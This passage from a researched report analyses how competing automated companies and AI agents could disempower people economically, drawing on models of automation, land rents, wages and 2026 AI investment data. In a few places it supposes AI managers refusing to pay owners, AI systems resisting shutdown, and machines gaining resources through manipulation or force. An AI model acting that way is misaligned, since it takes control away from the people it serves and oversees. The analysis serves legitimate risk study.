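Christiano made a similar argument about individuals. He estimated that if one person saved 95% of her income while others saved 99%, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, her share would fall by only about 31%, which strengthens his point, and her wealth would grow nearly 6,900-fold.

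Human review is different because it adds to the cost of each sale. If a battery costs 90 to make and sells for 100, a company that spends 2 per battery on review still earns 8. If competition pushes the price down to 91, it loses 1 on each battery while rivals that skip review earn 1. A company can afford any extra cost smaller than the gap between the market price and its other costs. At 91, it might still survive by reviewing one order in ten, which would cost about 0.2 per battery.

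The delay caused by human review can hurt a company more than the cost. Most of the shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market favoured the first offer they received. If business customers did the same, a company that took a day to review each order could lose most of its sales, even if it paid its reviewers very little.

But the competition that makes review unaffordable also lowers prices, which benefits buyers. For nobody to benefit, the savings would have to be lost along the chain of companies, or the lack of review would have to cause harm that outweighs them.

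Critch's argument is strongest for spending on safety. Suppose ten companies share a river, and each has one owner who lives beside it. Each year, a filter costs a company 3, and a company without one does damage of 1 to each of the ten owners. A manager loyal to his company's owner gains her 2 by removing the filter, because she saves 3 and suffers only 1 in added damage. But if all ten managers do this, each owner saves 3 and suffers damage of 10, which leaves her 7 worse off than if every company had kept its filter.

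No manager has betrayed its owner, so this answers Christiano's question with a decision a loyal company might actually make. It is also an ordinary externality, and a loyal manager would have good reason to tell its owner about the problem and support a rule requiring filters. If the owners were running out of water, the managers would also profit from supplying it. Perfectly loyal companies could therefore leave everyone worse off, but they would reach the end of Critch's story only if they kept failing to make a deal while their owners' lives were at stake.

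The last step is easier to explain if the companies are misaligned. A company that refuses to pay dividends when its owners ask for them has a different goal from its owners. Competition doesn't explain the refusal, since the battery maker that paid dividends survived. Christiano's objection seems right about that part of the story.

### Selection for growth

Some writers argue that companies with goals of their own would spread even if nobody set out to build them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He suggested that unrestrained competition could favour beings that only work and multiply over those that spend time on leisure, art or friendship. He thought preventing this might require global coordination.

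In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to AI systems. He argued that evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which is specific to living things. Applied to automated companies, they are:

- Variation: some companies leave more control and profit to people than others do.
- Inheritance: new companies copy the software and policies of successful ones.
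- Differences in growth: the companies that leave less to people grow faster as a result.

Suppose companies that never pay dividends make up 1% of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grow by 15%. The companies without dividends would make up half the economy after about 108 years. If the others grew by 19%, it would take about 550 years. Selection can favor these companies even if their advantage is small, but it may do so very slowly.

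The constant growth rates in the first calculation are unrealistic over such a long period. At 15% a year, even the slower companies would grow to more than three million times their original size in 108 years. They would run short of land, energy or materials long before then, and once they did, either group could expand only by taking resources from the other.

None of the three conditions is guaranteed. A law that required human review at every company would remove the variation in that respect, unless companies could move somewhere without such a law. Inheritance is weaker among companies than among animals, because an owner can change a company's policy overnight. An investor can also buy a company that hoards its profits and pay them out, as corporate raiders did in the United States in the 1980s.

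Companies may need to reward people in order to grow. A company that would never pay its shareholders would struggle to sell new shares, except to buyers who hoped to resell them, so it would have to grow mostly from its own profits. A rival that promised dividends could raise money from investors and expand faster. As long as people hold most of the capital, selection may favour companies that serve their owners, or at least appear to.

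### Ownership, competition law and shutdown

The law currently supports the objection that people will always be the final owners, since shareholders can replace a company's directors and courts can enforce shareholders' rights. But an owner doesn't have to be a person. A foundation with no shareholders controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, for example. That foundation has a human board and a purpose that benefits people, but an automated company would need neither if the law allowed a program to replace the board.

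In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might already let a person form a limited liability company, put a program in charge and then withdraw, leaving the company with no owner. Other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept such an arrangement. If courts did, Alexander's chain of ownership would no longer have to end with a person, though someone would still have had to give the money away.

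Owners are also free to spend their dividends, and most people eventually do. In 2019, Christiano warned that the companies or their advisers might mislead owners about what they are getting. Owners could reduce this risk by asking for cash, which is harder to fake than a report that a river is clean. But cash gives them control over resources only if someone will still sell them what they want.

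Competition law could help or hinder. A regulator who looks only at prices may have no case against companies that sell cheaply, as those in Critch's story do. Competition law also normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, which Critch gives as a reason boards might fail to negotiate a slower pace. A government can overcome that obstacle by requiring human review at every company, so that the boards do not need their own agreement.

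People have so far been able to stop automated organisations. One of Alexander's examples was the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain and followed its members' votes through code. In June 2016, a few weeks after he wrote, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the fund's money, some $50 million. The following month, most of the people running the network adopted new software that reversed the theft. The founders of Ooki DAO, a similar organisation, had hoped to put it beyond the reach of regulators, but in 2023 an American court ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542 and close its website.

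Few people depended on either organisation, which made intervention easier. In a podcast interview, Filan and Christiano (2021) discussed a world in which people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Christiano thought this would eventually be impossible to reverse, because people would have no other way to get the work done, the AI systems could resist, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would oppose the change. In the version of Critch's story in which banks adapt, governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war with the companies and the people who depend on them.

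If closing these companies would seriously harm people, the companies must still be providing something people need. People are then better off with the companies than they would be after a sudden shutdown, but they could be much worse off than in an economy that had kept human control from the start. Shutdown is therefore most practical early on, when the companies are least harmful and the evidence against them is weakest.

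### Agent-owned accounts and companies in 2026

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes the kind of financial system that Critch's companies would need. Xu notes that AI agents currently can't own assets, sign binding contracts or receive payments themselves, so a person or company has to hold the bank account, legal identity or cryptographic keys for them.

In the proposed system, each agent would have its own digital wallet and an identity based on cryptographic keys, which it could create without a government's approval. An agent that hires another to run a calculation would deposit the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. The contract would release the money when the second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work. Card companies often charge at least 30 cents per payment, so they can't handle a purchase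 worth a tenth of a cent. Xu expects blockchain networks to make such payments practical.

Agents could also use their earnings to buy processor time and electricity. Xu describes the result as a closed loop in which agents maintain themselves without human financial help, and regards this as an advantage. It resembles Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, but people who owned the processors and power stations would receive income from the agents' payments. They would stop receiving it only if these suppliers also became ownerless or never paid out their profits.

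Smart contracts suit work that a program can check. They can confirm that an agent ran a calculation, but not that the calculation was useful to anyone. Xu also acknowledges that agents have no motives of their own, so someone else has to set their goals. An agent with its own wallet would keep pursuing its goal even after the person who set it had lost interest or died.

In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced services that let agents pay with their users' cards, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a system for programs to pay one another online. These services could make trade between agents faster and more common, but the money still belongs to a person or a company. Similarly, an agent ran much of Anthropic's office shop, but Anthropic supplied the money, bore the losses and could replace the agent at any time.

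### How experts rate the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see one another's answers and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts rated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of risk could be by 2030, both if companies and governments carried on as before and if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

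One of the 24 categories covers risks from interactions between AI agents. The experts did not rate it among the five most severe. Assuming precautions are taken, they gave every category a chance of catastrophe above 5%, and only five a chance above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not one of those five, so the experts' estimate for them lies between about 5% and 10%.

Two of the categories rated most severe are also relevant to the production web:

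| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI | 18% | 11% |

The experts believed precautions would do more to reduce the danger from competition. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers isn't enough, because a developer that slows down to improve safety loses business while the benefits go to society at large. The ten companies beside the river face the same problem. Saeri and colleagues discuss remedies such as regulation, liability and compulsory insurance, which would make each company bear more of the harm it causes.

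The figures are averages of personal judgements, and experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. A chain of failures among trading agents could count as one even if people still owned every company. The ratings suggest that many experts take competition and multi-agent failures seriously, but they are not estimates of how likely a production web is.

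## Economic growth that does not reach human consumers

Critch's production web is an extreme version of a familiar economic worry that output could grow without giving people more to consume. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, counts a new robot the same way as a meal. People could miss out on such growth because the economy invests too much of its output, or because machines outbid them for land and energy.

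### Why companies have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* begins its economic argument by stating that US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Consumer spending was still about 68% of GDP in 2025. The labour share depends on the measure used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for nonfarm businesses was above 60% for most of the late twentieth century but fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

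According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, people influence the economy more through companies' need for workers and customers than through deliberate action such as strikes, boycotts and laws. A company that wants revenue has to make something people will buy, and one that wants skilled staff has to offer wages they will accept. If AI replaced most workers, companies would no longer need to attract them, and people without wages would have less to spend.

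Several incentives push companies toward automation. Training a human expert takes years, while a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules that mostly don't apply to software. Automation can also speed up simply because people expect it. If students avoid accountancy because they expect software to take it over, employers will have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to buy the software.

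*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if output grows from 100 to 10,000 while human consumption doubles from 70 to 140, people's share of output falls from 70% to 1.4%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy looks wealthy.

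Unlike absolute disempowerment, relative disempowerment does not leave people worse off than they are today. *Gradual Disempowerment* still counts it as an enormous loss compared with a future in which people get the same growth and keep control of it, because humanity would no longer decide what most of the world's resources are used for.

People can keep consuming as labour's share of income falls if they have income other than current wages, as pensioners and shareholders already do. The risk to consumption depends on what replaces lost wages, and companies have little reason to consider this when they decide whether to automate.

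*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the problem. Suppose 20 companies sell to one another's workers. Each can replace a worker with software and save $10,000 a year. The worker then spends less, which lowers the 20 companies' combined profits by $15,000, or $750 each. A company that replaces one worker therefore gains $9,250. But if all 20 do so, each saves $10,000 and loses $15,000, which leaves both owners and workers worse off.

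In the model, even a planner who cared only about profits would automate less than competing companies do. This result depends on money leaving the companies' market. In the example, the companies pay a vendor for the software. If the vendor's staff and owners spent that money at the same 20 companies, profits would fall by less, and might not fall at all.

### How more output can mean less consumption

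An economy doesn't need consumers to buy everything it makes, because companies can also sell machines to one another. The economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model shows what happens if too much output goes into machines and other capital. In the model, output depends on capital and labour, and people save a fixed share of output and invest it in new capital. Some of this investment replaces worn-out capital, and some equips a growing workforce.

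Suppose capital receives a third of income, 7% of capital wears out each year, and the economy grows by 3% a year in the long run. Investment must then equal 10% of the capital stock to keep up with wear and growth. For each unit of labour, adjusted for improving technology, this gives

y = k^(1/3) and s × y = 0.1 × k

where y is output, k is capital and s is the saving rate. Solving for output gives y = √(s/0.1). The table sets output to 100 at a saving rate of one-third.

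| Saving rate | Output | Investment | Consumption | Return on capital after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77 | 15 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 33.3% | 100 | 33 | 67 | 3.0% |
| 60% | 134 | 80 | 54 | −1.4% |

When the share of output invested rises from 20% to a third, people consume less at first and more later, as with ordinary investment. Raising the share from a third to 60% increases output by about 34% but permanently lowers consumption by about 20%, compared with staying at a third. The extra capital adds to output, but replacing it and keeping up with growth takes more than it adds. Total consumption still grows by 3% a year, so people might not notice that they could have had more.

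If an economy that saved 60% of its income cut its saving rate to a third, consumption would jump from 54 to 89, then settle at 67 as the excess capital wore out, never falling below 54. Economists call such an economy dynamically inefficient, meaning that everyone could consume more, now and later, if it invested less. This is a shared loss in the strict sense, and it can happen even if people own all the capital.

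Edmund Phelps showed in 1961 which saving rate gives the highest lasting consumption. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that people who save sensibly for retirement can exceed that rate even in a competitive market. In 1972 David Cass published a more general test for excessive saving, which also covers economies that never settle into steady growth. Automated companies that reinvested all their profits could cause the same excess even if nobody saved for retirement.

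### Why productive AI makes overinvestment less likely

By Diamond's condition, an economy is inefficient when capital earns less than the economy's growth rate. In the table, capital earns the growth rate of 3% when people save a third of their income, and it earns a negative return when they save 60%. AI that made capital more useful would raise its return, so the economy could invest more before it became inefficient. In Solow's model, consumption is highest when the saving rate equals capital's share of income, so if automation raised that share from a third to 60%, the best saving rate would also rise to 60%.

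*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) applies Diamond's test to an economy with AI capital. An advance in AI raises the return on capital, but it can also raise the growth rate of the working-age population. The economy therefore moves further from inefficiency only if the return rises more than the growth rate. Extra saving also pushes the return back down.

Full automation could make this kind of inefficiency impossible, even if people consumed almost nothing. Suppose machines produce everything, including more machines. Each £100 of machines makes £30 of goods a year, £10 of which replaces worn-out machines, so the return is 20% however many machines there are. If people reinvest half of the £30, they consume £15 and the economy grows by 5%. If they reinvest 90%, they consume only £3, but the economy grows by 17%, and after 15 years they consume more than if they had reinvested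 half.

The return is above the growth rate in both cases, so neither economy is dynamically inefficient. But if people reinvested everything, the economy would grow by 20% a year and nobody would ever consume any of its output. Diamond's test can't detect this harm because every pound invested could still pay for more consumption later, even if that consumption never happens.

Households that own the machines would be unlikely to let this happen. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), households own all AI capacity and choose how much to consume. Their consumption is

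C = (1 − βγ) × d × Y

where Y is output, d is the part of it that survives losses caused by misaligned AI, γ is the weight of AI in production, and β measures how much households value the future. If β is 0.9 and γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, households go from consuming 55% of surviving output to consuming 19%. Output must then grow almost threefold before they consume as much as they did. They accept this for the sake of higher consumption later, and the share they consume never reaches zero.

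Ownership also gives these households some control over AI. If they lose 20% of their income, they install 20% less AI capacity for the next period. The paper leaves open whether private AI investment is excessive in this version of its model.

### Wages under full automation

Most people live on wages rather than investments, so their gains from economic growth depend on their wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the view that earlier technologies mostly automated narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work. AI could compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs they would have moved into.

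A common reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine that costs £20 a day can do a worker's job, no employer will pay her more than £20 a day. She can still find work, but the wage may be too low to live on.

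Wages could rise before they fall. While AI can do only some tasks, the tasks left to people become more valuable, because cheap machine work is useless without them. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks that still need a person. *Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates this with a simplified model in which wages collapse before automation is complete.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the last stage as a balance between displacement, which shrinks the range of tasks that need people, and augmentation, which makes people more productive at the remaining tasks. In a simple case, if the range halves while workers become 50% more productive, labour income falls by a quarter. Growth elsewhere in the economy could offset this fall.

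In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, computers can do any valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. A job that computers need a lot of computing power to do could therefore still pay well, but labour's share of income falls towards zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing.

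*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks. Without a bottleneck task, output can keep growing only if that task becomes ever more valuable. If computing power is limited, people can keep such work because automating it costs too much. If computing power is unlimited, they can keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. The paper assumes that such tasks exist, so its result is reassuring only to the extent that this assumption is plausible.

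Physical work might protect wages only for a time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which production may require both machines and people at any given moment, but accumulating data and capital keep extending the range of tasks that machines can do. Growth can then accelerate until output becomes infinite in finite time, and labour becomes almost unnecessary. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is best read as a sign that something left out of the model, such as land or energy, would eventually limit growth.

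*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a more hopeful case, in which automation raises output, the capital stock and total consumption. In this case, automation makes existing capital obsolete at a much lower rate, 0.02 instead of 0.25, among other changes to the model. Consumption rises even though the return on investment falls as capital becomes more plentiful and the direct profits from automation are negative after costs.

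### When machines outbid people for land and energy

If companies could build as much of everything as they liked, each worker could have as much equipment as before, and full automation would not necessarily lower wages. But companies cannot build more land, so machines that use it leave less for people.

Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and labour, and a machine does as much work as a person. A country has 100 units of land and 100 workers. Companies then discover how to build machines that each cost 0.25 units of output a year to maintain and replace. They keep adding machines until another one would add no more output than it costs, which happens at 300 machines.

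| | Before | With 300 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages of the 100 workers | 50 | 25 |
| Rent paid to landowners | 50 | 100 |
| Upkeep of machines | 0 | 75 |

Output doubles, but three-quarters of the increase goes to maintaining machines. Human income rises from 100 to 125 if people own all the land. The wage of a worker who owns no land halves while rent doubles, so a year's pay rents a quarter as much land as before. Lower upkeep would widen the gap. If it halved to 0.125, wages would fall to 12.5 and rents rise to 200.

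*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) models this competition more generally. It treats both people and machines as entities that use up resources to maintain themselves or multiply and that supply labour in return. Economists normally call what people use "consumption" and what machines use "investment", but people and machines can each take resources from the other. In the model, unproductive machines compete with people for resources, but more productive ones can support a larger human population than the economy could without them.

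The model also allows an economy that contains only machines, so production doesn't logically require human customers. Whether people would disappear depends on how machines gain control of resources. Korinek suggests that they might do so within the market, by saving more patiently or producing more, or outside it, through manipulation or force.

Rents can also rise when people compete only with one another. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that automation raises the price of fixed resources, such as land, exactly when it reduces total spending on automated goods. Suppose every household spends £600 a month on automated goods and £400 on land, and automated goods halve in price. If households buy 20% more of these goods, each spends £360 on them and the remaining £640 on land, so rents rise by 60%. If they instead buy three times as many, each spends £900 on them, and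 rents fall to £100.

Higher rents harm only people who pay them to someone else. A family that owns its home pays the higher rent to itself. The paper therefore treats ownership as essential to the model, because prices alone don't show who gains.

Electricity is already a modest example of machines competing with people. The independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in the region that includes Virginia, estimated that current and expected data centres raised the cost of reserving power stations for the year from June 2025 by $9.3 billion, to $14.7 billion. Households pay part of this increase through their bills, and the money goes to the owners of power stations. The supply of power stations can also grow, unlike that of land.

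*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how such competition could end in absolute disempowerment. Food and housing could become unaffordable because they need land and energy, while goods that mainly need computing became very cheap. People might have unlimited entertainment but too little to eat. This would happen only if they lost most of their income from land and other property, as well as their wages.

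### How ownership could stop benefiting people

As long as capital and land belong to people who can spend the proceeds, someone benefits. In the land example, people as a group are better off with machines if they own more than three-quarters of the land. For no human to benefit, people would have to lose ownership of capital and land or be unable to spend the proceeds.

Property might pass to entities that no person controls, such as the ownerless companies that some lawyers think existing law permits. People would have to sell or give it to them, and might do so gradually. An owner who wants money now could sell land at a good price to an automated fund that invests for the long term, spend the money, and leave nothing to her children. Korinek suggests a "human reservation", in which people hold restricted property rights. A ban on selling the land to machines would protect later generations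 but prevent today's owners from profiting from such sales.

Owners might also keep their shares but be unable to withdraw the returns. For example, a government could freeze their accounts, or an AI manager could refuse to pay them and the courts could fail to remove it.

The remaining possibility is that competition forces companies to reinvest everything. The earlier example of the battery makers suggests that it usually wouldn't, since a company that pays dividends can grow more slowly and still survive. A fixed supply of land makes this less certain. If people hold 1% of the wealth in an economy that has grown 1,000-fold, they can buy ten times as many manufactured goods as everyone buys today. But if the other owners also want land, that 1% may buy only about a hundredth of the land.

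The claim that literally no human gains is therefore hard to defend. Growth that benefits only a few owners is much easier to imagine. The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households, so most people would depend on taxes and transfers if wages collapsed.

### Taxes, transfers and political power

Some economists think ownership and redistribution could solve the problem. Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that people who lost their jobs to machines could live comfortably if they owned investments. Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that full automation would concentrate wealth so much that governments would need steeply progressive taxes on capital, preferably worldwide. Korinek lists options including a regular income for everyone and steering technology away from harmful directions.

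Land is especially suitable for taxation because its owners can't respond by producing less of it. In the land example, rents rise from 50 to 100 and wages fall from 50 to 25. Taxing the rents by 37.5 and giving the money to workers would leave each group with 62.5, more than either had before. Any tax between 25 and 50 would make both groups better off. Workers who rent their homes would need a larger payment to cover the higher price of land, but the increase in rents could fund it.

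*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Governments have usually needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power to demand schools, services and votes. A government that took its revenue from AI companies and policed the country with AI would need them much less. It would also control their income, which would make opposing it harder.

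Rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources, are a partial precedent. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public, and *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that their citizens tend to be less involved in politics. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund.

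Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help cover a budget deficit, even though Alaskans could vote, work and leave the state. People who relied on such a payment for all their income would lose more from a cut and have fewer ways to resist it.

Pensioners give more reason for optimism. Companies don't need their labour, yet pensioners have considerable political power and receive large transfers in most rich democracies. But working people also support pensions because they expect to need them, and governments still depend on those workers. No country has tested whether voters could defend their incomes when hardly anyone's labour mattered. Broad ownership would be easier to secure while companies and governments still need workers.

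### AI investment in late 2026

AI investment has grown quickly but is still small compared with the whole economy. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Their total for 2026 could reach $740 billion. That is a little over 2% of America's annual output of roughly $32 trillion, although some of the money is spent abroad and some on things other than AI.

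Total American investment, including homes and roads, is a little over a fifth of GDP, far below the 60% in the Solow example. The saving rate alone can't rule out overinvestment, so economists test for it by comparing the cash that capital pays out with the cash invested in it. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Even that would be about 3.5% of American GDP.

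The spending has already reduced what some owners receive. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that the four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their operations produced. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. The founders of both companies hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else, so other shareholders can't force a payout, though they can still sell their shares to somebody who expects one later.

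The companies are investing because they expect people and businesses to pay for AI. In April 2026, Google had contracts worth more than $460 billion that it had not yet recorded as revenue, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). City AM's *Big Tech results* put sales of Microsoft's AI products at $37 billion a year, more than double the year before. Many of these customers are companies, but most of them expect to sell to people. Finance.ua also reports that Google has had difficulty earning as much advertising revenue from AI answers as from ordinary search links, which shows how much the business still depends on human shoppers. If too few customers appear, shareholders and lenders will lose money, while the owners of chip makers and construction firms will keep what they earned from the boom.

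So far, consumption has grown alongside investment. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. In that first estimate, consumer spending rose at a rate of 3.8%. Business investment rose by 12.7%, including a 37.4% increase for computers and related equipment. These totals don't show which households bought more.

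Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says that data centres squeezed out home building, which would be an early case of resources going to machines instead of people. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates, and notes that housing investment had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters. Both explanations could be right if technology companies' borrowing helped to raise interest rates. According to LaC News24, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, but this total doesn't show how much their borrowing affected mortgages.

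## How such outcomes could be detected

American consumers were still buying more in 2026 as technology companies spent record sums on AI, which is some evidence that people share in the growth. But GDP, consumer prices and company profits can all look healthy while an automated market leaves its participants worse off, because these figures don't show who finally receives the proceeds or what would have happened if the agents had behaved differently. Economists and computer scientists have developed tests that can show this, though most have yet to produce results for AI agents in real markets.

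### What the usual figures leave out

GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. It counts new machines as investment, but doesn't separately count materials that one company sells to another. In Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, the steel wouldn't be counted separately, but every new robot would add to GDP, even if no person consumed anything.

Net domestic product comes closer than GDP to measuring what people can consume, because it subtracts the cost of replacing worn-out capital. In the earlier example of 300 machines that compete with workers for land, output rises from 100 to 200, but upkeep takes 75, so net product is 125, which is what the workers and landowners receive. But net product still counts machines added to the stock, so a production web that kept expanding would look productive by either measure. GDP can also miss benefits, since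 a free chatbot that saves a student hours of work adds very little to it.

Competition authorities look mainly for harm to customers. Under the consumer-welfare standard, which has guided American courts since the late 1970s, courts mainly ask whether a company's conduct raises prices or reduces output, quality or choice. The standard suits a case against pricing agents that collude, but it is little help with the ten companies that removed their river filters, because their customers may pay less while the damage falls on people who live beside the water. It also gives no early warning about companies that sell cheaply until people depend on them.

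Owners can draw the wrong conclusion from their accounts. Once both firms in the earlier example have bidding systems, each firm's accountants would correctly report that its system adds 10 a year after its fee. But the two firms together earn 20 less than before they bought the systems.

Market statistics may show nothing unusual. In Kohli's simulated share market, annual volatility was 19.5% without AI wealth managers and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the deeper falls that the agents caused on the worst days.

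### Comparing the outcome with a benchmark

The most direct test is to compare a record of how each participant fared with a benchmark. The benchmark could be the best result a planner could achieve, the result of random choices, or the results from a period with the system switched off.

Researchers find the planner's result by modeling the system and calculating what would happen if one person controlled every agent, as in the study of the shared energy reserve. A gap between this result and the real one shows waste, but the gap alone isn't a reason for alarm, because every real system falls short of a planner who knows everyone's needs. The gap also doesn't prove that everyone is worse off. For example, a planner who ended the speed race between trading firms would help investors but take profits from the fastest firms.

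Random choice is a much lower standard, so agents that do worse than random are probably interfering with one another. Short trials are the main source of false alarms. The four coin-flipping agents described earlier overload their two-unit system in 31% of rounds on average, but in about one of every 40 trials of 30 rounds, they will overload it in at least half of the rounds by chance.

Switching the system off avoids the need for a model, but the test has to cover everyone at once. Companies usually test software by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest, which can give the wrong answer when users affect one another. Suppose a navigation app shows the new link to half of the 4,000 drivers on Braess's network, and the other half don't know about it. The 2,000 drivers who see the link all take it, and the others split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then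 carries 3,000 cars and takes 30 minutes.

| Who has the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 65 minutes |
| Half the drivers | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Everyone | 80 minutes | – |

The trial would suggest that the app saves 15 minutes. If the city then gave it to everyone, every driver's trip would take 15 minutes longer than if nobody had it.

Ride-hailing companies deal with this problem by switching a feature on and off for a whole city at a time, a design called a switchback experiment. Such an experiment would reveal the app's harm by comparing 80 minutes with the app on to 65 with it off. Weather or a holiday could cause a false alarm, so researchers would need to switch the app on and off many times in random order. They could also miss the harm if drivers remembered the link and kept using it while the app was off.

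Switching off a harmful system can also make it look essential. A company that has dismissed its purchasing staff would do badly in a month without its AI purchasing agents, even if it would have been better off never adopting them. The test works best before people have reorganised their work around the system.

### Asking users about a world without it

When nobody can switch a system off, researchers can ask its users how much switching it off would be worth to them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues did this for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They surveyed American college students in 2023 and based their main results on 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

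Each student named the price they would accept to leave the platform for four weeks under different conditions. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said a computer would draw a payment at random. A student whose price was lower than that payment would leave and receive the payment, and one whose price was higher would stay. Exaggerating would therefore not raise the payment and might lose it.

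| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | Need to receive $55 | Need to receive $47 |
| This student leaves after the researchers ask the other participants on campus to leave too | Need to receive $39 | Need to receive $37 |
| All participants on campus leave, including this student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Economists normally measure a product's value by asking how much money a person would need to give it up alone. By this measure, TikTok is worth $55 to its average user. But that figure includes the harm of being left out while everyone else stays. The average user would pay $24 for the whole group to leave, so leaving alone is $79 worse for them than leaving together.

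The two firms with bidding systems would answer in the same way. Firm A would need to be paid at least 10 to give up its system alone, because its profit would fall from 40 to 30. It would pay up to 10 for both firms to give up their systems, because its profit would then rise to 50.

A positive result shows that some people use a product they wish nobody had, but not that everyone loses from it. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), about 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. The rest would not, and the median Instagram user valued keeping the platform at $10. People who didn't use the platforms were more opposed to them, and would pay an average of $65 to remove TikTok and $39 to remove Instagram. Users and non-users of TikTok together would pay an average of $43 to remove it.

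The researchers also asked about navigation apps, which students wanted to keep even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. This suggests that the method doesn't make every product look harmful. But people can report only the harms they notice. The drivers on Braess's network might value an app that slows them all down, because each sees only that it finds the quickest route available.

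Some doubts remain about the numbers. The campus-wide departure depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers never did, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of success at only 45% on average. Many users also declined to take part, and they seemed to like Instagram more, since 39% of them preferred a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Only 33% of TikTok users said they preferred a world without TikTok, far fewer than would pay for their campus to leave.

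How much people value the alternatives to a platform also depends on who else leaves it. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025) that people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. Asking people only about leaving by themselves can therefore make a platform look harder to replace than it would be if everyone left.

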